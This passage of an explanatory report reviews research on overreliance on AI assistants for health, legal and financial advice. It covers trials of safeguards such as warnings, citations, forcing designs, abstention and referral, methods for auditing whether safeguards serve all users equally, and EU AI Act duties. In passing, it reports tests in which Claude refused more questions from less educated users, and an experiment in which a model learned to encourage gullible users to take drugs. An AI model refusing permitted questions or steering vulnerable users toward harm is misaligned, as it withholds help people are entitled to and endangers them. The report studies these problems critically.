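That figure doesn't measure how many people took a dangerous risk. Someone who asked about a mild cold may not have needed a doctor, while someone with chest pain who waited a week before following up may have been in serious danger. People who did follow up may have booked the appointment before they asked the assistant. The poll also did not check whether the advice was correct, so it can't show whether people skipped the doctor more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

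Cost affects reliance on an assistant differently in health and law. People with low incomes were more likely to tell KFF that cost or access to care was a major reason for using AI. In the federal courts, however, Cohen-Sasson found no clear sign that people who could not afford the filing fee were more likely to use AI. Courts had waived the fee in 27.3% of the AI-flagged cases and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of self-represented people with a waiver fell after ChatGPT's release, from 42.3% to 35.9%. The poorest people may be less able to use an assistant's help in court because pursuing a federal lawsuit can take months, while asking a chatbot about a rash takes a few minutes.

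Surveys also depend on people knowing what they did. Someone who glanced at a link may say they checked the source, and someone who accepted a wrong answer without noticing can't report it. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving survey participants a few answers with known errors and asking them to mark the errors. They could then compare people's scores with their education, confidence and checking habits.

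## Trials of safeguards that ask the user to check

A user-effort safeguard works only if the user does something, such as reading a warning or checking a source. A default safeguard, such as an assistant declining to answer when it is unsure, works without any action by the user. The public health argument about agency suggests that user-effort safeguards will mostly help people who already have knowledge and time. Several trials have tested whether these safeguards work at all, but few tested who benefits.

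### Warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to assistants that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer in their own name. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and not relying on it. Someone may, for instance, check an answer and still miss the mistake. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so it is often unclear why a safeguard failed.

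General warnings, which don't indicate which answers are wrong, had the weakest and most mixed results. In a randomised trial with medical students, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to how they used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, people who were taught to be wary of AI as a source became more sceptical of AI in general, but false claims written by AI did not influence them significantly less.

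An experiment with 400 people compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words with the highest model uncertainty, and advice that only implied an answer. At least some versions of each safeguard reduced overreliance, but the safeguards generally did not improve people's ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. In some versions, people became more confident after a poor decision.

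The review does not break these results down by education, literacy or expertise, and it notes that research on differences between users is limited. But it cites evidence that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI because it seems magical to them. The people who most need a warning may therefore be the least inclined to act on it, though researchers have not studied receptiveness and reliance together.

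A warning doesn't necessarily make the user responsible for checking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Sources and richer displays

Blanchard and colleagues find more encouraging evidence for citing sources, which makes answers easier to check. In one large experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant cited sources, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But citations seem to have misled some physicians in Chanda's dermatology study.

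In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues compared four displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The simplest showed only the AI's overall verdict on the price. The most detailed added separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict. With the most detailed display, people followed more of the correct advice than with the simplest (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's overall verdict.

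Written explanations were less harmful than the separate verdicts. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no clear change in how often people overrode wrong advice. But neither the explanations nor the verdicts helped people tell good advice from bad.

The researchers measured how much participants knew about cars, but they used this only to adjust the results. More knowledgeable participants overrode wrong advice more often. The researchers did not test whether the richer displays affected these participants differently, and they excluded professional car dealers and appraisers.

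### Making people think before they accept advice

Some safeguards, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Doctors use some of these, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such safeguards with an AI adviser. It was an early study to check directly whether they help some users more than others.

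The 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

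Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation. One asked people to decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

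When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

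The forcing designs did not improve average accuracy. People found the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with them and 56% with the ordinary designs. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people seem to have made less use of good advice even though they caught more bad advice.

The paper also reports that people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The direct comparison is less clear. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they trusted the AI and wanted to use the system only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation may simply mean that trusting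 people follow more advice, good or bad.

The researchers used four survey questions to divide participants into two halves by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They conclude that the forcing designs helped the upper half more. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half. It rose from 3% to 6% in the lower half, which could be due to chance. The upper half liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half rated both about equally.

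Need for cognition does not measure expertise, income, schooling or access to a doctor. A dietitian who dislikes puzzles, for example, would score low on it. The researchers treated the upper half as the advantaged group because earlier studies had found that such people benefit more from demanding software. They recorded education but did not analyse it, and only 14 of the 191 people who gave their details had no education beyond high school.

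**Questioning the AI's plan.** Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work. They asked 214 people to review five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of a news article, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the writing. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a crucial step failed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

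People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who imagined failures. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the prompts reduced overreliance. In the main text, the people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the work contained an error, but in the appendix, after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, they were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group. Participants rated the combined prompts as the most helpful despite the lack of a significant effect, so such ratings are weak evidence of whether a safeguard works.

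Ghosh and colleagues found no clear evidence that the prompts' effect on accuracy depended on people's thinking style or experience with AI. They did not break the results down by education or expertise, and a sample of 214 could easily miss a moderate difference. Their experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the unequal benefit in the meal experiment.

### A health lesson for people without a university education

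Another approach is to teach the people most at risk before they use the assistant. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, ran a randomised trial with Australian ChatGPT users who had no university education, because this group is more likely to have limited health literacy. They analysed results from 592 people. Six members of the public helped design the lessons and the study.

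One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and another viewed seven images covering the same content. The control group saw a poster about healthy eating. Everyone then rated seven health questions from 1 (definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (definitely try asking it). Four were lower-risk questions about general knowledge, such as what gout is. The other three were about matters that usually need a clinician's advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

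| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Both lessons made people less inclined to ask the riskier questions without putting them off the safer ones. A general warning can't do this, because it applies equally to every question. The lessons are also easier for a novice to follow than most safeguards, because deciding whether to ask a question is easier than judging the answer. In the earlier estimate of harm, they reduce the number of risky uses rather than the chance of missing an error.

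However, the trial measured what people intended to do just after the lesson, and they may act differently when they are worried about a symptom. Also, someone who can't see a doctor and decides not to ask ChatGPT about a blood test misses any right answer along with the wrong ones. The lessons describe ChatGPT as it was in late 2023 and early 2024, and people who avoid asking miss more right answers as assistants become more accurate.

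Ayre and colleagues broke the results down by health literacy and found no sign that the lessons' effect on the riskier questions depended on it. But only 103 participants had limited health literacy. A rough calculation suggests that the trial could reliably detect a difference in benefit between the literacy groups only if it was at least about 0.75 points on the five-point scale, which is larger than the animation's average effect of 0.70. The trial also included no university graduates, so it shows that a lesson can change the intentions of a higher-risk group, but not whether it would narrow the gap between that group and graduates.

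### Teaching people where a model fails

A more specific lesson describes the kinds of questions a particular model gets wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three subjects. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that a type of question is worth teaching about if the model often gets it wrong and it accounts for a large share of the model's errors.

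A better model may have fewer error-prone types of problem that users can be taught to avoid. The study identified the types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time, leaving out one extreme type. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid GPT-4o for that type would still have no warning about the other 88.8% of its errors.

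The researchers then tested the teaching on 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. After learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses, they judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail.

The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that did not fit. Someone who knows a subject might more easily recognise what type of question they are asking, but the study did not test this.

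The study compared people with and without a graduate background in computer science, which is closer to AI literacy than to domain expertise. People without that background improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it improved by 11. A safeguard that narrows the gap between groups should produce this pattern, but 20 people are too few to establish it. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

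The researchers had first tried to recruit participants online. In a pilot with six people, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses, so they recruited people they knew instead. Such teaching has therefore not yet been tested on the members of the public who might need it most.

An earlier study using the same descriptions found that the model's help did not make people more accurate at answering the questions. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can be right to avoid the model and still be unable to solve the problem.

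### How to audit a safeguard for unequal benefit

An audit compares experts and laypeople with and without the safeguard, just as a trial of an assistant compares them with and without the assistant. A group's benefit is how much the safeguard reduces its uncaught errors, and the audit subtracts one group's benefit from the other's.

The meal experiment shows how this works, with participants grouped into upper and lower halves by need for cognition. In the table, the figures before each arrow are for the ordinary designs and those after it are for the forcing designs. The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages and margins of error, and a positive number means the upper half benefited more.

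| When the AI was wrong | Upper half | Lower half | Difference in benefit (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% | 7 points (−15 to 29) |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% | 4 points (−12 to 20) |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% | 6 points (−2 to 14) |

The upper half benefited more on every measure, but the range for every difference includes zero, so the two halves may have benefited equally. Buçinca and colleagues analysed each half separately and found more significant improvements in the upper half. This doesn't test whether the halves differed, because an effect can be significant in only one group even when the true effects are the same.

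The table also shows why it matters to compare the gap between the halves before and after. The upper half initially accepted wrong advice more often, so the gap in overreliance narrowed from 27 points to 20, while the ratio between the halves stayed at 1.54. On finding the right ingredient, the halves started almost level and ended 3 points apart. As with the medicines helpline, whether the gap narrowed depends on the measure.

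Low overreliance can also be misleading. With the ordinary designs, people in the lower half accepted the AI's wrong ingredient less often than people in the upper half, but they chose another wrong ingredient more often (38% of the time, compared with 16%). An audit should therefore count correct final answers as well as rejected errors. It should also count correct AI suggestions that people reject, since forcing seems to have increased those.

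**How many people an audit needs.** Suppose each participant sees one wrong answer, about half of people catch it, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. With equal groups, they need roughly:

People needed to detect an average benefit ≈ 8 ÷ (benefit)²

People needed to detect a difference in benefit ≈ 32 ÷ (difference)²

A trial needs about 800 people to detect an average benefit of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference in benefit between two equal-sized groups takes about 12,800, or 16 times as many. Unequal groups raise the number further. If only 17% of participants had limited health literacy, as in the Australian trial, researchers would need about 1.7 times as many people as with equal groups.

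A trial can detect smaller effects when each person judges more cases. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge 16 cars each, which was enough to detect a 3.7-point difference in accuracy between one half of the participants and the other. But if half the people in each condition had been knowledgeable about cars, the difference in benefit between them and the rest would have needed to be about 8 points for the trial to detect it reliably. That is more than the 5.1 points by which the richest display raised accuracy overall.

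Researchers could also plant more errors, but people tend to check more when they expect errors. A safeguard that works with an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time may therefore help much less with one that is wrong once in 50 answers.

An audit also has to include people who ignore the safeguard. The Australian trial kept participants on the page until the animation had finished, which an ordinary website can't do. Suppose a lesson helps everyone who watches it catch 20 more errors in every 100, but 60% of well-informed users watch it and only 30% of other users do. On average, well-informed users would catch 12 more errors per 100 and the others 6 more, although a trial that made everyone watch would have found a gain of 20 for both groups.

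## Safeguards that do not rely on the user's skill

A default safeguard covers even people who would never think to check an answer, while a lesson helps only those who watch it. But a safeguard that prevents a novice's mistake may get in an expert's way.

### Asking for missing facts

An assistant can ask for the facts it needs before it gives advice, so the user does not have to know which facts matter. In the Oxford trial, one question about how the headache began might have sent the second participant to hospital. The assistant has to ask questions a layperson can answer, such as whether the pain started suddenly, because few people know whether they have a "thunderclap headache".

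The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. The Boston study of a chatbot that questions patients had no comparison group. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, adding facts to users' questions closed only part of the safety gap, but those facts came from rankings for a whole theme, such as debt management. An assistant that reads the message first could ask for more specific facts.

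Most of these questions will make no difference. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask what can replace chloride plan to eat the substitute. If the assistant asks all of them what the substitute is for, 99 people type a few extra words to prevent one poisoning. That seems worthwhile, but asking as many questions about a choice of font would only annoy people. The assistant could save time by answering and asking in the same reply, but a user in a hurry might then act on the answer and ignore the question.

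### Correcting a mistaken premise

Sometimes the mistake is in the user's question. Barnhart notes that people often phrase questions to fit what they already believe, and that ChatGPT has given contradictory answers to the same question depending on the phrasing. Both answers can seem equally convincing to someone with limited health literacy.

An assistant can reduce this problem by stating the correction in its first sentence, before anything that sounds like agreement. The student programmers did better with a chatbot that tended to correct them. But an ordinary assistant does not have the solutions and will sometimes tell a user who is right that they are wrong.

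Mistaken corrections are mainly a problem for experts. Suppose 20 in every 100 statements by novices are false, compared with 2 in every 100 by experts, and the assistant objects to 90% of false statements and 3% of true ones. For every 100 statements, a novice gets 18 justified corrections and about 2 mistaken ones. An expert gets about 2 justified corrections and 3 mistaken ones, and may reasonably start to ignore them all. A short reason or a source with each correction would help the expert decide which ones to take seriously.

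### Declining to answer when unsure

Developers can also design an assistant to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, then starts declining 10 questions, including six that it would have got wrong. A novice who catches 20% of errors would go from missing eight to missing about three, and an expert who catches 70% would go from missing three to about one. The gap between them shrinks from five errors to two, although neither has become better at checking. Both also lose four right answers, which the expert may be able to work out alone but the novice may not.

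Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they still get. In October 2026, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reported an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They first made each decision alone, then saw the AI's message and could change their answer.

One group got advice on all eight decisions. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when it judged that its advice would help. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

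| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstention therefore affected the two groups differently. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the fall among less confident people, taken alone, could be. People's reactions depended on how skilled they felt, while their accuracy before seeing advice made no detectable difference.

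Abstention seems to have kept confident people from becoming less willing to accept the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Confident people also reported less mental effort when the AI abstained, and the paper gives this as the explanation. But it estimates that the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the total 15-point difference in acceptance.

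The experiment does not show whether abstention protects people from errors, because the AI's advice was always good and the researchers withheld it at random. The paper recommends that companies offer abstention to confident, experienced users and constant advice to people who depend on guidance. If the assistant makes mistakes, that policy would remove the safeguard from many of the people least able to catch them. Fewer wrong answers may justify a small drop in how often those people accept advice.

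### Checking sources automatically

Court citations are a good test of automatic checking because public records show whether a case exists. Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a free web tool from the US non-profit Free Law Project. The user has to paste in the citation, and the tool looks up only the first citation in a longer passage, so this safeguard still depends on the user's effort.

Developers can automate the check with a version for software, which compares every citation in a document with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it cannot find. An assistant can also connect to Free Law Project's records and look up real cases while it writes. If a company built these checks into its assistant, they would protect people who don't know that a language model can invent a case. The assistant would still need a way to handle real cases that are missing from the collection.

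No lookup tool can determine whether a real case supports the claim, so somebody has to read the case. Checking whether a later court overturned it requires a citator, a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, although Free Law Project is building a free one.

Automatic checking therefore removes the mistake that takes the least legal knowledge to catch, but leaves those that take training or money to catch. Everyone should have fewer errors, but lawyers may have a larger relative advantage over laypeople in catching the ones that remain. A tick beside a citation could also give a layperson false confidence in a case that does not support the argument.

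### Using plain language

An assistant may not give a simpler answer even when the user asks for one. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which answers about a respiratory condition stayed at a reading level of US grades 12 to 14 after a request to simplify. They built MediClear, which simplifies by default. It answers questions about diabetes using material from health organisations, replaces about 30 medical terms with everyday ones and measures the reading level of its draft. If that is above sixth grade, it tries again, up to three times.

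Across 30 questions, the average reading level fell from grade 7.1 to grade 4.3, and 29 of the answers met the target. Ten people then rated MediClear's answers for ease, trustworthiness and overall satisfaction, and in 45 of 49 responses they said they would use it again. The researchers did not test whether people understood the answers or could spot mistakes in them.

Reading level has little to do with safety. MediClear's main measure is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

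Grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"Take one pill with food" and "Take ten pills with food" have the same number of words and syllables, so they get the same readability score. Simplifying can also remove a distinction that matters. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" loses nothing, but MediClear also replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test". Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over two or three months, and a patient could take "blood sugar test" to mean the finger-prick test they do at home.

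An assistant could avoid some of this by giving the plain term first and the technical one in brackets. A novice could then repeat the right term to a pharmacist, and an expert would know which test the assistant meant.

### Handing serious cases to a professional

For some problems, an assistant does best to refer the user to a person. OpenAI reports that it works with doctors to improve how ChatGPT detects distress and guides people towards professional care, and that ChatGPT now shows local helplines.

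This works only if the assistant recognises a serious case. In the test described earlier, ChatGPT Health underestimated some emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. According to Barnhart, it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate trip to the emergency department.

Somebody also has to be available to help. Advice to see a doctor protects only users who can find one, travel there and, often, pay. Barnhart reports that more than 150 rural US hospitals have closed or stopped admitting patients since 2010. In one US survey, 43.6% of 564 people said they had taken antibiotics without a prescription, and their reasons included transport, insurance and the cost of a visit.

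Refusing to answer can therefore harm people who don't have a doctor, even if it protects those who do. Suppose the assistant would be right 90% of the time, a doctor 95%, and the user guessing alone 50%. If the assistant refuses and tells everyone to see a doctor, the chance of getting the right answer rises from 90% to 95% for people who can see one, but falls to 50% for everyone else. Giving its best answer along with the referral would avoid much of this loss, unless a wrong answer would be so dangerous that no answer is safer.

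Barnhart proposes building these tools into clinics and public health services to complement their staff. That would make the handover closer to a default safeguard, because a nurse could contact the patient instead of waiting for the patient to find help. But it requires staff, and the places where people most depend on chatbots may have few available.

### Testing for the worst-served group

Average results can hide the effect of a safeguard. In the abstention experiment, acceptance rose by 15.1 points among the confident quarter of participants and fell by 5.3 points among the rest. Weighted by group size, the changes nearly cancel out, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that abstention had no effect. For this reason, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* recommends separate results for different kinds of users.

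A stricter release test would judge a model by the group it serves worst. The developer would recruit people from each group, give them the same tasks and record how many end up making a safe decision. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of users | Safe decisions with model A | Safe decisions with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 20% | 99% | 95% |
| Other people with good health literacy | 60% | 97% | 95% |
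| People with limited health literacy | 20% | 85% | 92% |
| Average | | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Worst-served group | | 85% | 92% |

Model A is safer on average, but model B is safer for the worst-served group. Among 1,000 users, choosing model B would prevent 14 unsafe decisions by people with limited health literacy and cause 20 more among everyone else. That may be worthwhile if the others can recover more easily from a mistake, but the developer should check whether they can.

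Ranking models only by their worst result can also give too much weight to a small difference. A model that scores 93% for every group would rank above one that scores 92% for one group and 99% for the others. A more sensible rule might require at least 90% for every group, then choose the passing model with the best average. In the example, only model B passes.

When samples are small, a group can by chance look badly served. Suppose a model's true score is 92% for each of ten groups, and the developer tests 100 people in each. The lowest score will typically be about 88%. Developers therefore need large samples and should retest the lowest-scoring group with new people.

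They should also find out how each group does without the assistant. If people with limited health literacy make safe decisions only 75% of the time alone, both models help them, and blocking both would leave them worse off.

For these tests, developers need to know which group each person belongs to, and some of that information is sensitive. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may use this data only when strictly necessary and when other data would not work, and they must delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require developers of ordinary assistants to run the tests.

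### Should an assistant adjust to the user?

A developer could spare experts much of the inconvenience by applying stronger safeguards only to users who seem uneducated or vulnerable, but the assistant would then have to profile people who may have wanted only an answer. It could also become condescending or withhold information from the users it judges to be uneducated or vulnerable. Models have already done this in tests. For example, Claude refused more questions from less educated users.

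Many of the assistant's guesses about who needs extra protection would be wrong. Suppose 150 of 1,000 users need it, and the assistant recognises 70% of them but also flags 20% of everyone else. It will flag 275 people, of whom 170 do not need the protection, and miss 45 who do. These rates may be optimistic, since the model in Neplenbroek's audit could not infer users' education from a conversation better than chance.

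One alternative is to give everyone the same strong protection. Nobody has to reveal anything about themselves, and people who don't know they need help still get it. However, experts have to answer needless questions and read explanations of things they already know. Strong protection should not mean frequent refusals, which do the most harm to people with no other source of help.

Settings let experts avoid some of this burden. A pharmacist could choose technical language once and get shorter answers from then on. But people choose settings according to how expert they feel, and the man with bromism might well have chosen the expert version because he had studied nutrition. Novices may also never open the settings menu. Letting users adjust vocabulary and length is therefore safer than letting them turn off source checks or emergency warnings.

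An assistant could instead adjust only to facts that users volunteer. Someone who mentions kidney disease should get different advice about painkillers, and few people would find that intrusive. But people may leave out the fact that matters most. It would help if the assistant asked for a particular fact and explained why, and the user would still be free to refuse.

How readily an assistant should believe what users say about themselves also depends on whether the claim would make it more or less careful. If someone falsely claims to have kidney disease, the assistant will probably be more careful than necessary, but if someone falsely claims to be a pharmacist, it may leave out a warning they need. The assistant can therefore believe the first claim readily but should be more cautious about the second, especially when a mistake could be serious.

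Everyone should get source checks, clear corrections and emergency warnings, because these barely inconvenience experts. Users can also choose the style of the answers, and the assistant can adapt its advice to the facts they share. This combination would still give some vulnerable people advice that doesn't fit their circumstances, but nobody would get less information because of a guess about their education.

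### What developers ask of their models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. To address the harm that a model's own mistakes can cause, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that models should express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make informed decisions. Expressing uncertainty is a default safeguard, but using the information well still depends on the user. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

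*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a rule from the February 2025 version that models should provide information without giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice that requires a licence. OpenAI set this rule at the "developer level", so a company that builds a product on the model can change it, but an ordinary user cannot. A hospital could therefore allow more detailed advice for its doctors, while someone at home could not get that advice just by claiming to be a doctor.

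OpenAI does adjust to one inferred trait, the user's age. In its post on protections for teenagers, it described the early stages of introducing a model that predicts age. Age is easier to define and verify than expertise or vulnerability, but a wrong prediction may still block an adult's access to information or leave a teenager without a protection.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, treats a user's claim of expertise as evidence, but allows that the claim may be false. In the January 2026 version, Claude may give more latitude to someone asking about maximum drug doses if there is good evidence that they are a doctor, but should remember that people can pose as one. Claude should also adjust its behaviour when there are signs that a user is a child, but should not assume this from inconclusive evidence.

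### Who has a legal duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties to "providers", which develop AI systems or have them developed, and "deployers", which use them. According to 9am.works, a site for freelancers, people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers under the Act. A freelancer who uses an assistant to draft a client's proposal is a deployer, but a person who asks it about their own symptoms is not.

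The table shows the rules most relevant to users' knowledge, including the 2026 amendments.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Exploiting vulnerability (Article 5) | Anyone who sells, supplies or uses the system within the Act's scope | Not exploit certain vulnerabilities in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Since 2 February 2025 |
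| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system possible for people to oversee effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the earlier one is for listed uses such as hiring.

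The European Union's AI literacy duty became weaker in July. Companies previously had to ensure AI literacy among their staff. Now they must "take measures to support" it, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies. Before the change, the European Commission had advised that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Neither version requires a company to teach its customers how an assistant fails.

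The oversight rules are more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the current legal text, requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose competent people for this work. Competent overseers can still miss errors, as the trial of AI-trained doctors showed.

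For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person missed 30% of errors independently, both would miss only 9%. In practice, both may miss the same convincing errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

These rules do little for someone using an ordinary chatbot at home. Most of these chatbots are probably not high-risk systems under the Act. Even if one were, the user would not count as a deployer, so nobody would have to provide a competent overseer unless a hospital or another organisation was deploying the system.

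The ban on exploiting vulnerability can protect members of the public directly. According to the online guide *Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It can apply even if the company did not intend this effect.

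Lack of knowledge is not on the list, and an honest error about a drug dose would probably not count as exploitation. A model that learned to encourage gullible users to take drugs, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would be a stronger case, but only if their gullibility came from one of the listed causes. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that authorities must assess each case individually. The July amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material but left the rule on vulnerability unchanged.

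Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about six months later, found no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's prohibitions.
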